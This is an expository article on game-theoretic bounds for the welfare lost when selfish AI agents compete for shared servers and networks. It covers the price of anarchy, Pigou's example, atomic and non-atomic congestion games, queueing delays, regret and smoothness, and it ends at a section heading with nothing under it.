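# Bounding welfare loss when selfish AI agents share infrastructure

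## How is the cost of selfishness measured?

The price of anarchy, a concept from game theory, measures how much a group loses when each member looks after its own interest and nobody coordinates them. It compares two total costs: the one reached once everyone has settled into choices that no one would change alone, and the lowest one a central planner could reach by assigning the choices. Researchers have calculated it for road traffic, internet routing, shared servers and auctions.

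The same question now arises for AI agents, meaning software that chooses actions on behalf of a user or owner. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists compute budgets, bandwidth, memory and execution slots among the resources these agents compete for, and describes how requests that make sense for each agent can together overload the shared supply. In this field, "selfish" means that an agent considers only its own cost or payoff, and does not imply malice.

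### Two servers

Suppose a very large number of AI agents, each working for a different user, have one job each to send to one of two servers. The slow server takes one second however many jobs arrive. On the fast server, if a fraction x of the agents use it, each of them waits x seconds. The fast server therefore never takes longer than the slow one, and it is quicker if even a few agents use the slow one. So every agent picks the fast server, x rises to 1, and everyone waits one second, as long as they would have on the slow server.

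A planner would send some jobs to the slow server. With a fraction x on the fast one, the average wait is x·x + (1 − x)·1. This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of a second. Selfish choice produces an average wait of 1 second, so the ratio of the selfish average to the planned one is 4/3.

The gap arises because each agent ignores the delay it causes others. Total waiting on the fast server is x², which grows at rate 2x as more agents join. Half of that increase is the newcomer's own wait, and the other half is the extra delay for everyone already there. The planner stops adding jobs when 2x reaches 1, but selfish agents keep joining until x reaches 1. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) works through the same numbers for traffic on two parallel links, and shows that 4/3 is also the worst ratio for very small agents on any network whose delays rise linearly with load.

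Theorists call this Pigou's example, after the economist Arthur Pigou, whose 1920 version described carts on two roads but gave no numbers. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, reprints the passage. Pigou observed that moving a few carts from one road to the other might greatly ease traffic on the first while barely slowing the second, and that a well-chosen tax could bring this about. According to McDonald, Pigou wanted to show that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much, and wasn't really interested in traffic. The economist Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the congested road would charge an efficient price without a tax. Pigou dropped the roads from later editions, and transport economists returned to the example in the 1950s.

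### Equilibrium, and who counts as small

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. The state need not be a good one, and several agents may still be able to gain by changing their choices together.

Wardrop developed a closely related idea in the 1952 paper *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, which describes two ways traffic might divide among routes. In the first, now called a Wardrop equilibrium, all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be quicker. In the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. Wardrop thought the first "quite a likely one in practice", because drivers keep switching routes until no switch would save them time. The price of anarchy is the average journey time in the first case divided by the average in the second. Wardrop only plotted the two averages against each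 other, for an invented case with three routes, and remarked that the advantage of the second division was not very great there.

Sharing servers and sharing roads are both congestion games, in which agents choose resources and each resource's cost depends only on how many agents use it. A resource's latency function gives its delay at each load. If an agent needs several resources, such as the links along a path, its cost is the sum of their costs. The social cost is the total cost to all agents, found by multiplying each resource's number of users by its cost per user and adding the results.

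The agents in the server example were non-atomic, meaning that each was too small to affect the wait on its own. Atomic agents each carry a noticeable share of the load, and a game between them can have equilibria with different total waits. Suppose there are ten agents, the fast server takes k/10 of a second when k of them use it, and the slow server always takes one second. All ten using the fast server is a Nash equilibrium, because each waits one second and would wait just as long on the slow server. The total wait is 10 seconds. Nine on the fast server and one on the slow is also an equilibrium. The nine wait 0.9 seconds each, and the tenth waits one second and would still wait one second if it joined them, so the total is 9.1 seconds. A planner would put five on each server, for a total of 7.5 seconds. Roughgarden proves that all the equilibria of a non-atomic game have the same total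 wait.

### From equilibrium to ratio

The price of anarchy is the social cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. For the ten agents it is 10/7.5, again 4/3. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, which gives 9.1/7.5, or about 1.21. For both ratios, 1 means the equilibrium has the lowest possible social cost, and larger values are worse.

Researchers usually state the price of anarchy for a whole class of games. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) defines it as the largest ratio that any game in the class can produce. An operator can therefore rely on the bound while knowing only the general form of the latency functions, without knowing the layout of the network or who will use it.

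The best and worst equilibria can be far apart. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) gives a case in which k users need the same connection and share its cost equally. They can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k. With a hundred users on the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who switched alone would also pay 1, so nobody gains by switching. The users can therefore stay stuck at a hundred times the necessary cost, even though everyone sharing the cheap link is also an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is 100 and the price of stability is 1. Anshelevich and colleagues argue that a network protocol in effect proposes a solution that each user accepts or rejects, so its designer should look for the best equilibrium. When no protocol mediates, the worst equilibrium is the safer guide.

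For auctions and markets it is more natural to add up value than cost. The efficiency ratio is the welfare at the worst equilibrium as a share of the maximum, so 1 is still perfect but now smaller is worse. One figure cannot simply be converted into the other. Suppose each job in the first server example is worth as much to its user as two seconds of waiting. Equilibrium leaves each user with 2 − 1 = 1, the planner's split leaves an average of 1.25, and the efficiency ratio is 0.8. If each job is worth ten seconds, the efficiency ratio is 9/9.25, about 0.97. The price of anarchy is 4/3 either way. (Nobody pays a seller in this example. Where there is one, the result also depends on whether welfare includes the seller's revenue.)

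Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the measure in *Worst-case Equilibria* (1999) to quantify how much performance the internet loses because its users act without a central authority. Computer scientists already had ratios for the loss from not knowing the future and from limited computing power, and this one was meant to capture the loss from lack of coordination. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst because they wanted to measure the loss from having no coordination at all.

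They also defined social cost differently, as the expected load on the busiest link rather than the sum used above. In their simplest case, there are two jobs of length 1 and two identical links, and each job's owner picks a link by coin toss. This is an equilibrium because, when one owner tosses a coin, the other expects the same load on either link. The jobs land on the same link half the time, giving the busiest link a load of 2, and otherwise its load is 1. The expected load is therefore 3/2, compared with an optimum of 1. They proved that the ratio never exceeds 3/2 on two identical links, however many jobs there are. They called the measure the "coordination ratio". Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) adopted it in the journal version of the paper.

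### What the ratio leaves out

A ratio has no units. A price of anarchy of 4/3 may mean a third of a millisecond or a third of a day, and a perfect score is compatible with a poor system. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, modelled a simplified Amsterdam metro, with 100 travellers starting in the west and 100 in the east, at three stages of its expansion. The price of anarchy was 1.0 at every stage. The total cost at equilibrium nevertheless fell from 9,700 to 7,349 and then to 6,648 as lines opened. (New links do not always help; when one raises everyone's cost, the effect is called Braess's paradox.)

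The ratio does not measure fairness either. In the same model, the gap in average cost between western and eastern travellers was 27 at the first stage, 13.75 at the second and 4.52 at the third, although the ratio was a perfect 1.0 at all three. When Michailidis and colleagues let the travellers learn their routes by trial and error, they found that an expansion could raise both efficiency and inequality, because fast learners took the new routes before others had adapted. Sometimes the planner creates the inequality. In the first server example, all agents wait equally long at equilibrium, but under the planner's split half of them wait twice as long as the other half. No agent is worse off than at equilibrium, but all of the gain goes to those on the fast server.

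Third, the measure omits how likely the worst equilibrium is. Hill and colleagues add up how much each agent would lose by switching, alone, from its equilibrium choice to the choice a planner would give it. They prove that this sum is zero in any game that attains the worst-case ratio for its class, so every agent is indifferent between the two choices. Roughgarden's chapter gives an example with four agents on a network. The best equilibrium has a total cost of 4, which is also the optimum. The worst has a total cost of 10, with two agents bearing a cost of 3 each and two bearing 2 each. In that worst equilibrium, any one agent could switch to its planned route without changing its own cost.

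That makes the worst equilibrium easy to leave, which is some reassurance to anyone who worries that the bounds describe rare cases. It does not show how likely that equilibrium is, though, and leaving it may not help much. When all ten agents use the fast server, any one of them could move away without waiting longer. Once one has moved, the other nine strictly prefer to stay, so the group saves only 0.9 seconds of a possible 2.5.

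### Regret

All this assumes that agents find an equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou conceded that a Nash equilibrium is "not trivial to reach without coordination". In a review of the field, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) notes that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, so simple learning rules can't be expected to find one quickly.

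Low regret is an easier standard for an agent to meet. An agent's regret is how much worse it did on average than it would have done with the best single fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose an agent splits a thousand jobs between two servers and waits 0.8 seconds per job on average. If sending every job to the faster server would have reduced the average wait to 0.7 seconds, the agent's regret is 0.1 seconds per job. An agent is called no-regret if its regret falls to zero over time, whatever the other agents do.

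When every agent manages this, their joint behaviour forms a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over joint choices in which no agent would gain by committing to one fixed choice. In the earlier example of two jobs and two identical links, a traffic light could send the jobs to opposite links, choosing at random which job gets which link. Each job would then always have a link to itself. An owner who ignored the light and always used link 1 would collide with the other job half the time, so neither owner gains by committing to one link.

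"Coarse" means that the agent decides whether to deviate before it learns its own instruction. Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties hurt both players. Suppose the players alternate evenly between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, so each averages 0. A player who switched to always playing rock would still average 0, while always playing paper would lose an average of 3.5 a round and always playing scissors 2.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet a player who is told to play paper knows the opponent will play scissors and would rather play rock. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the larger set includes odd arrangements like this one, so a bound that covers the whole set is a stronger guarantee.

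The agents' own history can correlate their choices, so they don't need a signal such as a traffic light. Hartline shows that agents have no regret exactly when the record of their past joint choices forms a coarse correlated equilibrium, even if the choices never converge.

### Two kinds of AI agent

Some AI agents are learning algorithms with a fixed update rule. One such rule, exponential weights, gives each option a weight, multiplies that weight by a factor above one whenever the option does well, and picks at random in proportion to the weights. With two servers and waits of between zero and one second, the bound in Hartline's review limits its expected regret after 10,000 rounds to about 0.017 seconds per job, provided it sees how both servers performed in each round. The travellers in the Amsterdam model use another rule, Q-learning. Each keeps a running estimate of every route's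 cost, usually takes the route with the lowest estimate, and occasionally tries one at random. Mathematicians can prove theorems about a fixed rule, but having one doesn't ensure good behaviour, and Q-learners need not reach a Nash equilibrium.

Other AI agents are language models given a goal in their prompt. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), 18 such agents repeatedly chose routes through a small network, using a written summary of earlier rounds. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), each agent decided at every step whether to try for a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many others were competing. These agents have no short update rule to analyse, so whether they have low regret must largely be tested by experiment. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that average regret shrank over time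 for a large portion of the loss sequences tested, and in repeated games. This is encouraging but weaker than the guarantee for exponential weights, which holds even for the worst-case loss sequence.

Language model agents may also lack the independent randomness of no-regret algorithms. Hartline proves that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret, and exponential weights in effect makes an independent random choice every round. Copies of one language model that read the same evidence may all choose the same server. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the loss arose even though the evidence was correct. Agents completed more jobs when each group member received a different number than when all received the same one, although the overall rates of choosing each option were nearly identical.

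## How much can selfish routing and server choice cost?

The ratio of 4/3 in the two-server example is the worst possible for very small agents and linear delays. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) first proved this in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, and Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) gave a proof that takes only a few lines in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*. Several of the other bounds below come from changing one of the steps in this short proof.

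### The 4/3 bound

Suppose every link or server has an affine latency function qx + r, where x is its load and q and r are nonnegative. For each link, let f be its load at equilibrium and x its load under another routing of the same traffic, such as the planner's.

The proof begins by freezing every delay at its equilibrium value, qf + r. At those delays all the agents are already on their quickest routes, so no other routing of the same traffic can be cheaper. Adding up over all the links gives

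Σ (qf + r)·f ≤ Σ (qf + r)·x

The left-hand side is the social cost at equilibrium. A condition like this, which compares one point with every permitted alternative, is called a variational inequality.

The right-hand side differs from the true cost of the alternative routing because delays would change if the traffic moved. On a link that loses traffic, the frozen delay is too high and overstates the link's cost by (qf + r)x − (qx + r)x = qx(f − x). For a given f, this is largest when x = f/2, so the overstatement is at most qf²/4, which is no more than a quarter of the link's equilibrium cost, (qf + r)f. On a link that gains traffic, the frozen delay is too low and understates the link's cost, so the bound still holds.

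So the equilibrium cost is at most the true cost of the alternative plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost. Subtracting that quarter from both sides shows that three quarters of the equilibrium cost is at most the true cost of any alternative, including the planner's, so the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. In the two-server example, every inequality holds with equality. Both frozen delays are one second, so the planner's split costs 1 at frozen delays. Its true cost is 3/4, and the difference is exactly a quarter of the equilibrium cost.

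Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses prove the second step geometrically in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. On a graph of delay against load, a link's equilibrium cost is the area of a rectangle of width f and height qf + r. The overstatement is the area of a smaller rectangle inside the triangle between the delay line and the top of the large rectangle. The smaller rectangle can fill at most half of the triangle, and the triangle is at most half of the large rectangle, so the overstatement is at most a quarter of the link's equilibrium cost.

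The bound applies when a great many small data flows share bandwidth on links where delay grows in proportion to traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos mention a model by Friedman in which such delays arise when selfish users transfer files under a congestion-control protocol such as TCP.

### Why the layout drops out

The proof uses the network's layout only in the first step, and only because the planner has to route the same traffic over the same links. The remaining steps consider one link at a time, so a network with any number of links is no worse than its worst link. Two parallel links are enough to produce that worst case.

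*The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) proved this for much more general latency functions. If the class of latency functions includes constant ones, the ratio in even a large network never exceeds the worst ratio possible on two parallel links. This holds even though traffic between different pairs of endpoints can interfere in ways that a central controller might prevent. The operator of a data-centre network can therefore use the bound without knowing the layout, though the actual loss may well vary with the layout.

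This independence holds for non-atomic agents and total delay. Roughgarden points out that when agents carry a noticeable share of the traffic, general networks can be worse than parallel links.

### Delays that rise faster than load

For steeper latency functions, only the quarter in the second step has to change. If the delay is a polynomial of degree at most p with no negative coefficients, the small rectangle can fill a larger share of the big one, namely

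β = p / (p + 1)^(1 + 1/p)

and the price of anarchy is 1/(1 − β). For p = 1, β is 1/4 and the ratio is 4/3. For p = 2, 3 and 4, the ratios are 1.626, 1.896 and 2.151.

A variant of the two-server example reaches each of these values. Suppose the fast server takes x⁴ seconds when a fraction x of the agents use it. Everyone picks it and waits one second. The planner would send 67% of the jobs there, where they would take 0.2 seconds, and the rest to the slow server. The average wait would fall to 0.465 seconds, so the average under selfish choice is 2.151 times as long. With a steeper curve, the planner can make the fast server almost instantaneous by diverting only a few jobs, so the optimal average tends to zero while the selfish one stays at one second. As the degree p increases, the ratio grows slowly but without limit, in proportion to p/ln p, and is about 18 at degree 100.

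Transport engineers commonly use degree-4 polynomials to model delay on roads. In computing, the polynomial bound would suit a server that slows more and more sharply as jobs compete for its memory.

These figures allow for all of the delay coming from congestion. Correa and colleagues also considered links on which the delay with no traffic is at least a share η of the delay at equilibrium. The congestible part of the cost is then at most 1 − η of the total, and the bound drops to 1/(1 − (1 − η)β). If η is one half, the bound for degree 4 falls from 2.151 to 1.365, and the affine bound falls from 4/3 to 8/7. Whatever the shape of the latency functions, the ratio is at most 1/η, which is 2 when η is one half. These smaller bounds are relevant to agents calling a distant data centre, where much of the wait is the time signals take to travel.

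### Agents that carry a noticeable share

The affine bound rises from 4/3 to 5/2 for atomic agents, such as a few large tenants of a compute cluster who each place whole jobs on particular servers and cannot split them. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein proved this in 2005, as did Christodoulou and Koutsoupias.

The first step of the earlier proof has to change, because an agent that moves takes its own load along. Suppose each agent adds one unit of load to every server it uses. If a server has f jobs and an agent joins it, the agent finds f + 1 jobs there. The equilibrium condition now gives only

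Σ (qf + r)·f ≤ Σ (q(f + 1) + r)·x

where x is again the load under the planner's choice. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, set out the constants that complete the argument. For whole numbers, x(f + 1) is never more than (5/3)x² + (1/3)f². The equilibrium cost is therefore at most 5/3 of the optimal cost plus 1/3 of the equilibrium cost, which rearranges to 5/2. (The same inequality makes these games "smooth", a property that extends the bound to agents who never reach an equilibrium.)

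The extra 1 makes lumpy agents do worse. A very small agent leaves its server as soon as another is slightly quicker. A large one also counts the delay its own job would add at the new server, so it may stay even when that server is much less busy.

Three agents are enough to reach the full factor of 5/2. Suppose they are arranged in a circle and share six servers, each of which takes as many seconds as it has jobs. Every agent has two home servers, G and H. It can run its task in turn on those two, or on the H servers of both other agents and the G server of the next agent in the circle. If all three use their home servers, each task takes 1 + 1 = 2 seconds, for a total of 6. If all three use the other option, each H server has two jobs and each G server has one, so each task takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 seconds, for a total of 15. An agent that switched to its home servers alone would be the third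 job on H and the second on G, so its task would still take 5 seconds. No agent gains by switching alone, although the total time is 15/6 = 5/2 times what it would be if all three used their home servers.

The bound is slightly higher, about 2.618, when agents place different amounts of load. If each agent can divide its load among several routes, the bound is at most 3/2.

The gap between large and small agents widens sharply as delays get steeper. Aland and colleagues later calculated the exact ratios for atomic agents of equal size, which are about 9.6, 42 and 268 for degrees 2, 3 and 4. The non-atomic ratios for these degrees are all below 2.2. The atomic ratio grows roughly like p raised to a multiple of p, while the non-atomic ratio grows like p/ln p. The worst-case bound therefore guarantees an operator almost nothing if its servers slow down sharply under load and a few big agents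 dominate the traffic.

The worst-case ratio can fall as the number of agents grows. In *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) calculate that on two identical links where the delay equals the load, the worst equilibrium for an even number N of agents has a ratio of 1 + 1/N, which is 3/2 for two agents and 1.01 for a hundred. They also cite work showing that games with many agents behave approximately like non-atomic ones, which would make 4/3 the relevant bound. But each agent has to be small compared with the load on the servers it uses, and having many agents in total doesn't guarantee that. If the circle of three agents grows to a thousand, with each using the H servers of its two neighbours, the ratio stays at 5/2 because no server ever has more than two jobs.

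Piliouras and colleagues raise two objections to the 5/2 bound. First, the equilibria that reach it are unstable under common learning rules, so agents are unlikely to settle there. Second, the bound fails if r can be negative, even when every actual delay is positive and rises with load. For example, suppose two agents choose between two servers, each of which takes k − 0.99 seconds when it has k jobs. With one job on each server, the total delay is 0.02 seconds. If both agents choose by coin toss, which is an equilibrium, each expects to wait 0.51 seconds, so the expected total is 1.02 seconds, 51 times as long. An operator who fits a straight line to measured delays could easily get a negative r, and the 5/2 bound would then not apply.

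### When the last job to finish is what counts

All these bounds concern total delay. If a team can't use any results until a whole batch of training runs is done, the finishing time of the busiest server matters more. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used this measure when they introduced the price of anarchy.

Suppose there are m identical servers, and each job's owner wants the server running that job to finish all its work as early as possible. At equilibrium, let the busiest server have L hours of work. If it has only one job, no planner could do better, because that job has to run somewhere. If it has two or more, the shortest takes at most L/2 hours. That job's owner would move it to any server with less than L/2 hours of work, so every other server must have at least L/2. The total work is then at least L + (m − 1)L/2, and under any assignment some server has at least 1/m of that, or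 L(m + 1)/(2m). The price of anarchy is therefore at most 2m/(m + 1), which is 4/3 for two servers, about 1.82 for ten, and always less than 2.

For two servers, jobs of 2, 2, 1 and 1 hours attain the bound. If the long jobs share one server and the short jobs share the other, the busier server needs 4 hours. Moving a long job would not help its owner, who would still wait 4 hours. A planner would put one long and one short job on each server and finish in 3 hours.

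This result holds only if each owner chooses a definite server. If owners choose at random, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose there are m jobs of equal length and m identical servers, and every owner picks a server at random. This is an equilibrium, as in the earlier case of two jobs and two links. The planner would give each server one job, but random choice leaves some servers with none and others with several. With a thousand servers, the busiest has about 5.5 jobs on average. The busiest server's expected load grows in proportion to ln m/ln ln m. Roughgarden and Tardos credit Mavronicolas and Spirakis with the first tight results for any number of links, in a special case, and Czumaj and Vöcking with the general result. When servers differ in speed, the ratio can grow slightly faster, as ln m/ln ln ln m. Random choice describes agents that send jobs to a server pool without seeing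 the queues.

### Servers near capacity

Polynomial delays stay finite however much traffic arrives, but real servers have limited capacity. A standard model of a queue with random arrivals gives an average delay of 1/(u − x) seconds, where u is the number of jobs the server can process per second and x is the number that arrive per second. If a server can process 100 jobs per second, the average delay is 20 milliseconds when 50 jobs arrive per second and 1 second when 99 arrive.

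No constant bound holds for such servers. Roughgarden proved that if the total traffic is at most R and every server has a capacity of at least u, where u is larger than R, the price of anarchy is

½ (1 + √(u / (u − R)))

This grows without limit as R approaches u. The condition is demanding because every link has to be able to carry all the traffic. Roughgarden (2009) gives a version for networks of any size. If a share β of every link's capacity is unused, the ratio is at most ½(1 + 1/√β). (This β is unrelated to the one for polynomials.)

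In an example with 10% spare capacity, 90 jobs arrive per second and a nearby server can process 100. A distant data centre always takes 100 milliseconds per job. If all the jobs go to the nearby server, its delay is 1/(100 − 90) seconds, also 100 milliseconds, so nobody gains by switching. A planner would send about 68 jobs per second to the nearby server and 22 to the distant one. The nearby jobs would then take 32 milliseconds each, and the overall average would be 48. The ratio of the selfish average to the planner's is 2.08, as the formula gives for β = 0.1.

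Roughgarden concludes that even 10% spare capacity is enough for near-optimal routing. "Near-optimal" seems generous, since the guarantee allows delay to double. By the same formula, 1% spare capacity gives a bound of 5.5, 25% gives 1.5, and 36% brings it back to 4/3. Still, the first few per cent lower the bound the most. In *Over-Provisioning and Atomic Selfish Routing*, Roughgarden (2016) presents the result as a rigorous justification for the common practice of building communication networks with more capacity than they need.

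Some resources have a hard limit instead of a queue, such as a fixed number of execution slots. Correa and colleagues found that the worst equilibrium can then be arbitrarily bad, even with affine delays. In their example, traffic of size 1 can take either of two routes, each with one fast link and one slow link. Each fast link has a delay in seconds equal to its load and a capacity of 1/2, and each slow link takes one second. The planner sends half the traffic along each route, and everyone takes 1.5 seconds. But a connection with no delay also lets agents use both fast links in succession. If half the agents do so, they fill both links and take one second each. The other half find both routes blocked and have to use a backup link that takes M seconds. If M is 100, the average is 50.5 seconds, about 34 times the optimum.

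The planner's routing is also an equilibrium in that example. Correa and colleagues proved that, with hard limits, the best equilibrium is always within the bound for the same latency functions without limits. For affine delays, it is therefore at most 4/3 times the optimum. An operator can compute such an equilibrium efficiently, but would still have to get the agents to adopt it.

Replacing a hard limit with a queue can increase total delay. In another of their examples, traffic of size 2 chooses between a one-second link with a capacity of 1 and a two-second link with no limit. With a hard limit, one unit uses each link and the total delay is 3, which is optimal. With a queue instead, agents keep joining the first link until it is as slow as the second. The total delay is then 4, however sharply the queue's delay rises near capacity.

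### More capacity instead of control

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that selfish routing by non-atomic agents never causes more total delay than optimal routing of twice as much traffic through the same network. The result requires only that latency functions are continuous and never fall as load rises.

In *Resource Augmentation*, Roughgarden gives a simple proof for parallel servers. Suppose r units of selfish traffic all experience delay L at equilibrium, so the selfish cost is rL. Now suppose a planner routes 2r units. The servers that carry less than they did at equilibrium carry at most r in total, so at least r must go to servers that are at least as busy as before, where the delay is at least L. That traffic alone costs at least rL, so the planner's cost is at least the selfish cost. If the planner routes (1 + δ)r instead, the same argument shows that the selfish cost is at most 1/δ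 times the planner's.

The server with a delay of x^p shows why the factor has to be 2 in general. When p is large, a planner can route one unit of traffic with almost no delay, but each job in a second unit has to wait a full second. For affine delays, Correa and colleagues show that a factor of 5/4 is enough, so selfish routing causes no more total delay than optimal routing of 5/4 as much traffic.

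Comparing different amounts of traffic is more useful when restated in terms of hardware. For servers with a delay of 1/(u − x), Roughgarden shows that selfish routing with every capacity doubled is at least as good as optimal routing with the original capacities. An operator faces this choice when deciding whether to buy more servers or build a central scheduler. In the example with 90 jobs per second, the scheduler would cut the average delay from 100 milliseconds to 48. Doubling the nearby server's capacity would cut it to 1/(200 − 90) seconds, or 9 milliseconds, without a scheduler.

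The guarantee is of little use when optimal routing of twice the traffic would be very slow, because it ensures only that selfish routing of the actual traffic is no slower. It also depends on agents being small or able to split their traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos show that no similar theorem holds in general for a finite number of agents who must each use a single path, although a version holds if no agent controls too much traffic and delays do not rise too steeply with traffic.

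### Very light and very heavy traffic

The worst-case ratio usually occurs only with a particular amount of traffic and particular latency functions. In the first two-server example, suppose the total traffic is M instead of 1, and the fast server still takes x seconds at load x. Up to M = 1/2, selfish agents and the planner both put all traffic on the fast server, so the ratio is 1. It rises to 1.125 at M = 0.75 and to 4/3 at M = 1. Beyond that, the extra agents use the slow server under either arrangement. The total latency is M with selfish agents and M − 1/4 at the optimum, so the ratio falls to about 1.03 at M = 10.

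Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) proved in *When is selfish routing bad?* that this pattern is general. In any network with polynomial delays, the price of anarchy tends to 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy. This holds for any layout and any number of origins and destinations, as long as each origin-destination pair keeps a fixed share of the total traffic. The result is consistent with the 4/3 bound. Some affine network has a ratio of 4/3 at any given amount of traffic, but no single network keeps that ratio as its traffic grows or shrinks.

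When traffic is light and one route is quickest on an empty network, the agents and a planner would both send all the traffic along it. But if several routes have no delay when empty, the agents and the planner may divide the traffic quite differently, however little there is. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that the ratio of the agents' total delay to the planner's still converges to 1 as traffic shrinks, provided the delays grow regularly enough. They also construct a network of three parallel links where it does not converge. The delays on two of the links oscillate around a power of the load, and the oscillation repeats at every scale, so the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic. Such functions are unlikely to describe a real server.

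For a single origin and destination, the light-traffic theorem also covers the standard queueing models, so it applies to a group of agents sending requests to one lightly used model-hosting service. The heavy-traffic theorem is less useful for servers because it assumes that delays remain finite at any load. This excludes queues close to capacity, where the ratio can be largest. A ratio near 1 also does not mean that waits are short. In the two-server example at M = 10, every agent waits one second. According to Correa and colleagues, the problem at that point is a lack of capacity, not a conflict of incentives.

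Large losses therefore occur only at intermediate levels of traffic, but that range can be wide. In an exercise, Roughgarden has readers construct, for any chosen number, a network of many parallel links whose price of anarchy stays above that number as traffic falls from some level to half that level.

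## Do the bounds hold if agents keep learning and never reach an equilibrium?

The 4/3 and 5/2 bounds compare the planner's assignment with an equilibrium, but AI agents that keep adapting to one another may never reach one. A learning rule is uncoupled if each agent updates its behaviour from its own payoffs, without knowing anyone else's. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) cites proofs that no uncoupled rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Many rules converge in congestion games, but Chotibut and colleagues show that a common rule with a fixed learning rate can oscillate forever in these games if demand is high enough.

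For total delay, both bounds hold as long as the agents have low regret. This is because of a property called smoothness, which Roughgarden set out in full in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015), after a first version in 2009.

### Smoothness

Take any two outcomes of a game: s, which describes what the agents are doing, and s*, the planner's assignment. Suppose agent 1 alone switches to its planned choice while everyone else stays put, and record its cost. Then put agent 1 back, do the same with agent 2, and so on. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes, these costs add up to at most λ times the social cost of s* plus μ times the social cost of s:

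Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s)

Here Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is agent i's cost when it alone switches to s*ᵢ. Roughly, small λ and μ mean that the other agents can do only limited harm to any one agent.

If s is a Nash equilibrium, a price-of-anarchy bound follows in one line:

C(s) = Σ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s)

The equality is the definition of social cost. The first inequality holds because no agent gains by switching alone, and the second follows from smoothness. If μ is less than 1, moving μ·C(s) to the left and dividing by 1 − μ shows that the equilibrium's social cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum.

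The earlier proof for atomic agents and affine delays has this form. Its whole-number inequality limits the sum of the switching costs to 5/3 of the planned social cost plus 1/3 of the current one, so λ = 5/3, μ = 1/3 and λ/(1 − μ) = 5/2. *Learning in Games* (2016) notes that the 4/3 bound for non-atomic agents also has this form, with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4.

That inequality holds for any whole numbers of jobs, so s need not be an equilibrium. Suppose three agents all use one of three identical servers, each of which takes as many seconds as it has jobs. The total delay is 9 seconds, and a planner could cut it to 3 by giving each agent its own server. If each agent in turn used its planned server while the other two stayed where they were, the one already in the right place would wait 3 seconds and the others 1 second each, for a sum of 5. Smoothness requires only that this sum be at most (5/3)·3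 + (1/3)·9 = 8, so it holds even though the total delay is three times the optimum. The first inequality fails because two of the agents would gain by moving, which makes the total delay of 9 larger than the sum of 5.

### Why low regret is enough

That step can hold on average without holding in every round. Let δᵢ(t) be what agent i would have saved in round t by switching alone to its planned choice. It can be negative. In each round, smoothness gives

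C(sᵗ) = Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, sᵗ₋ᵢ) + Σ δᵢ(t) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(sᵗ) + Σ δᵢ(t)

Now average over T rounds and rearrange as before. The average social cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus the sum of the agents' average savings divided by 1 − μ. Since an agent's planned choice is the same in every round, it is one of the fixed choices that regret compares against, so the agent's average saving cannot exceed its regret. This gives

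average social cost ≤ (λ·optimum + total regret) / (1 − μ)

The atomic affine bound is 2.5 times the optimum plus 1.5 times the total regret. If the optimum is 10 seconds per round and ten agents each have a regret of 0.1 seconds, the bound is 26.5 seconds instead of 25. As regret goes to zero, the bound approaches the original 2.5 times the optimum.

Regret can also be measured as a percentage. If each agent's average cost is at most 1 + ε times what its best fixed choice would have cost, Roughgarden's theorem bounds the ratio at 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) for the same games. The bound is 2.89 when agents are within 10% of their best fixed choice and 5 when they are within 50%. At 200%, these values of λ and μ give no bound, though other values still do.

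In one of Roughgarden's examples, play never settles. Four agents share six servers, numbered 0 to 5, and each server takes as many seconds as it has jobs. In every round the agents use either the three even servers or the three odd ones, with two agents on one server and one on each of the others, and they cycle through all such arrangements. An agent waits 1.5 seconds on average. It would also have averaged 1.5 seconds if it had always used the same server, so it has no regret. Yet in every round three servers are idle, and either of the agents sharing a server could have halved its wait by moving to one of them. The total delay per round is 6 seconds, which is 1.5 times the optimum of 4.

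### The price of total anarchy

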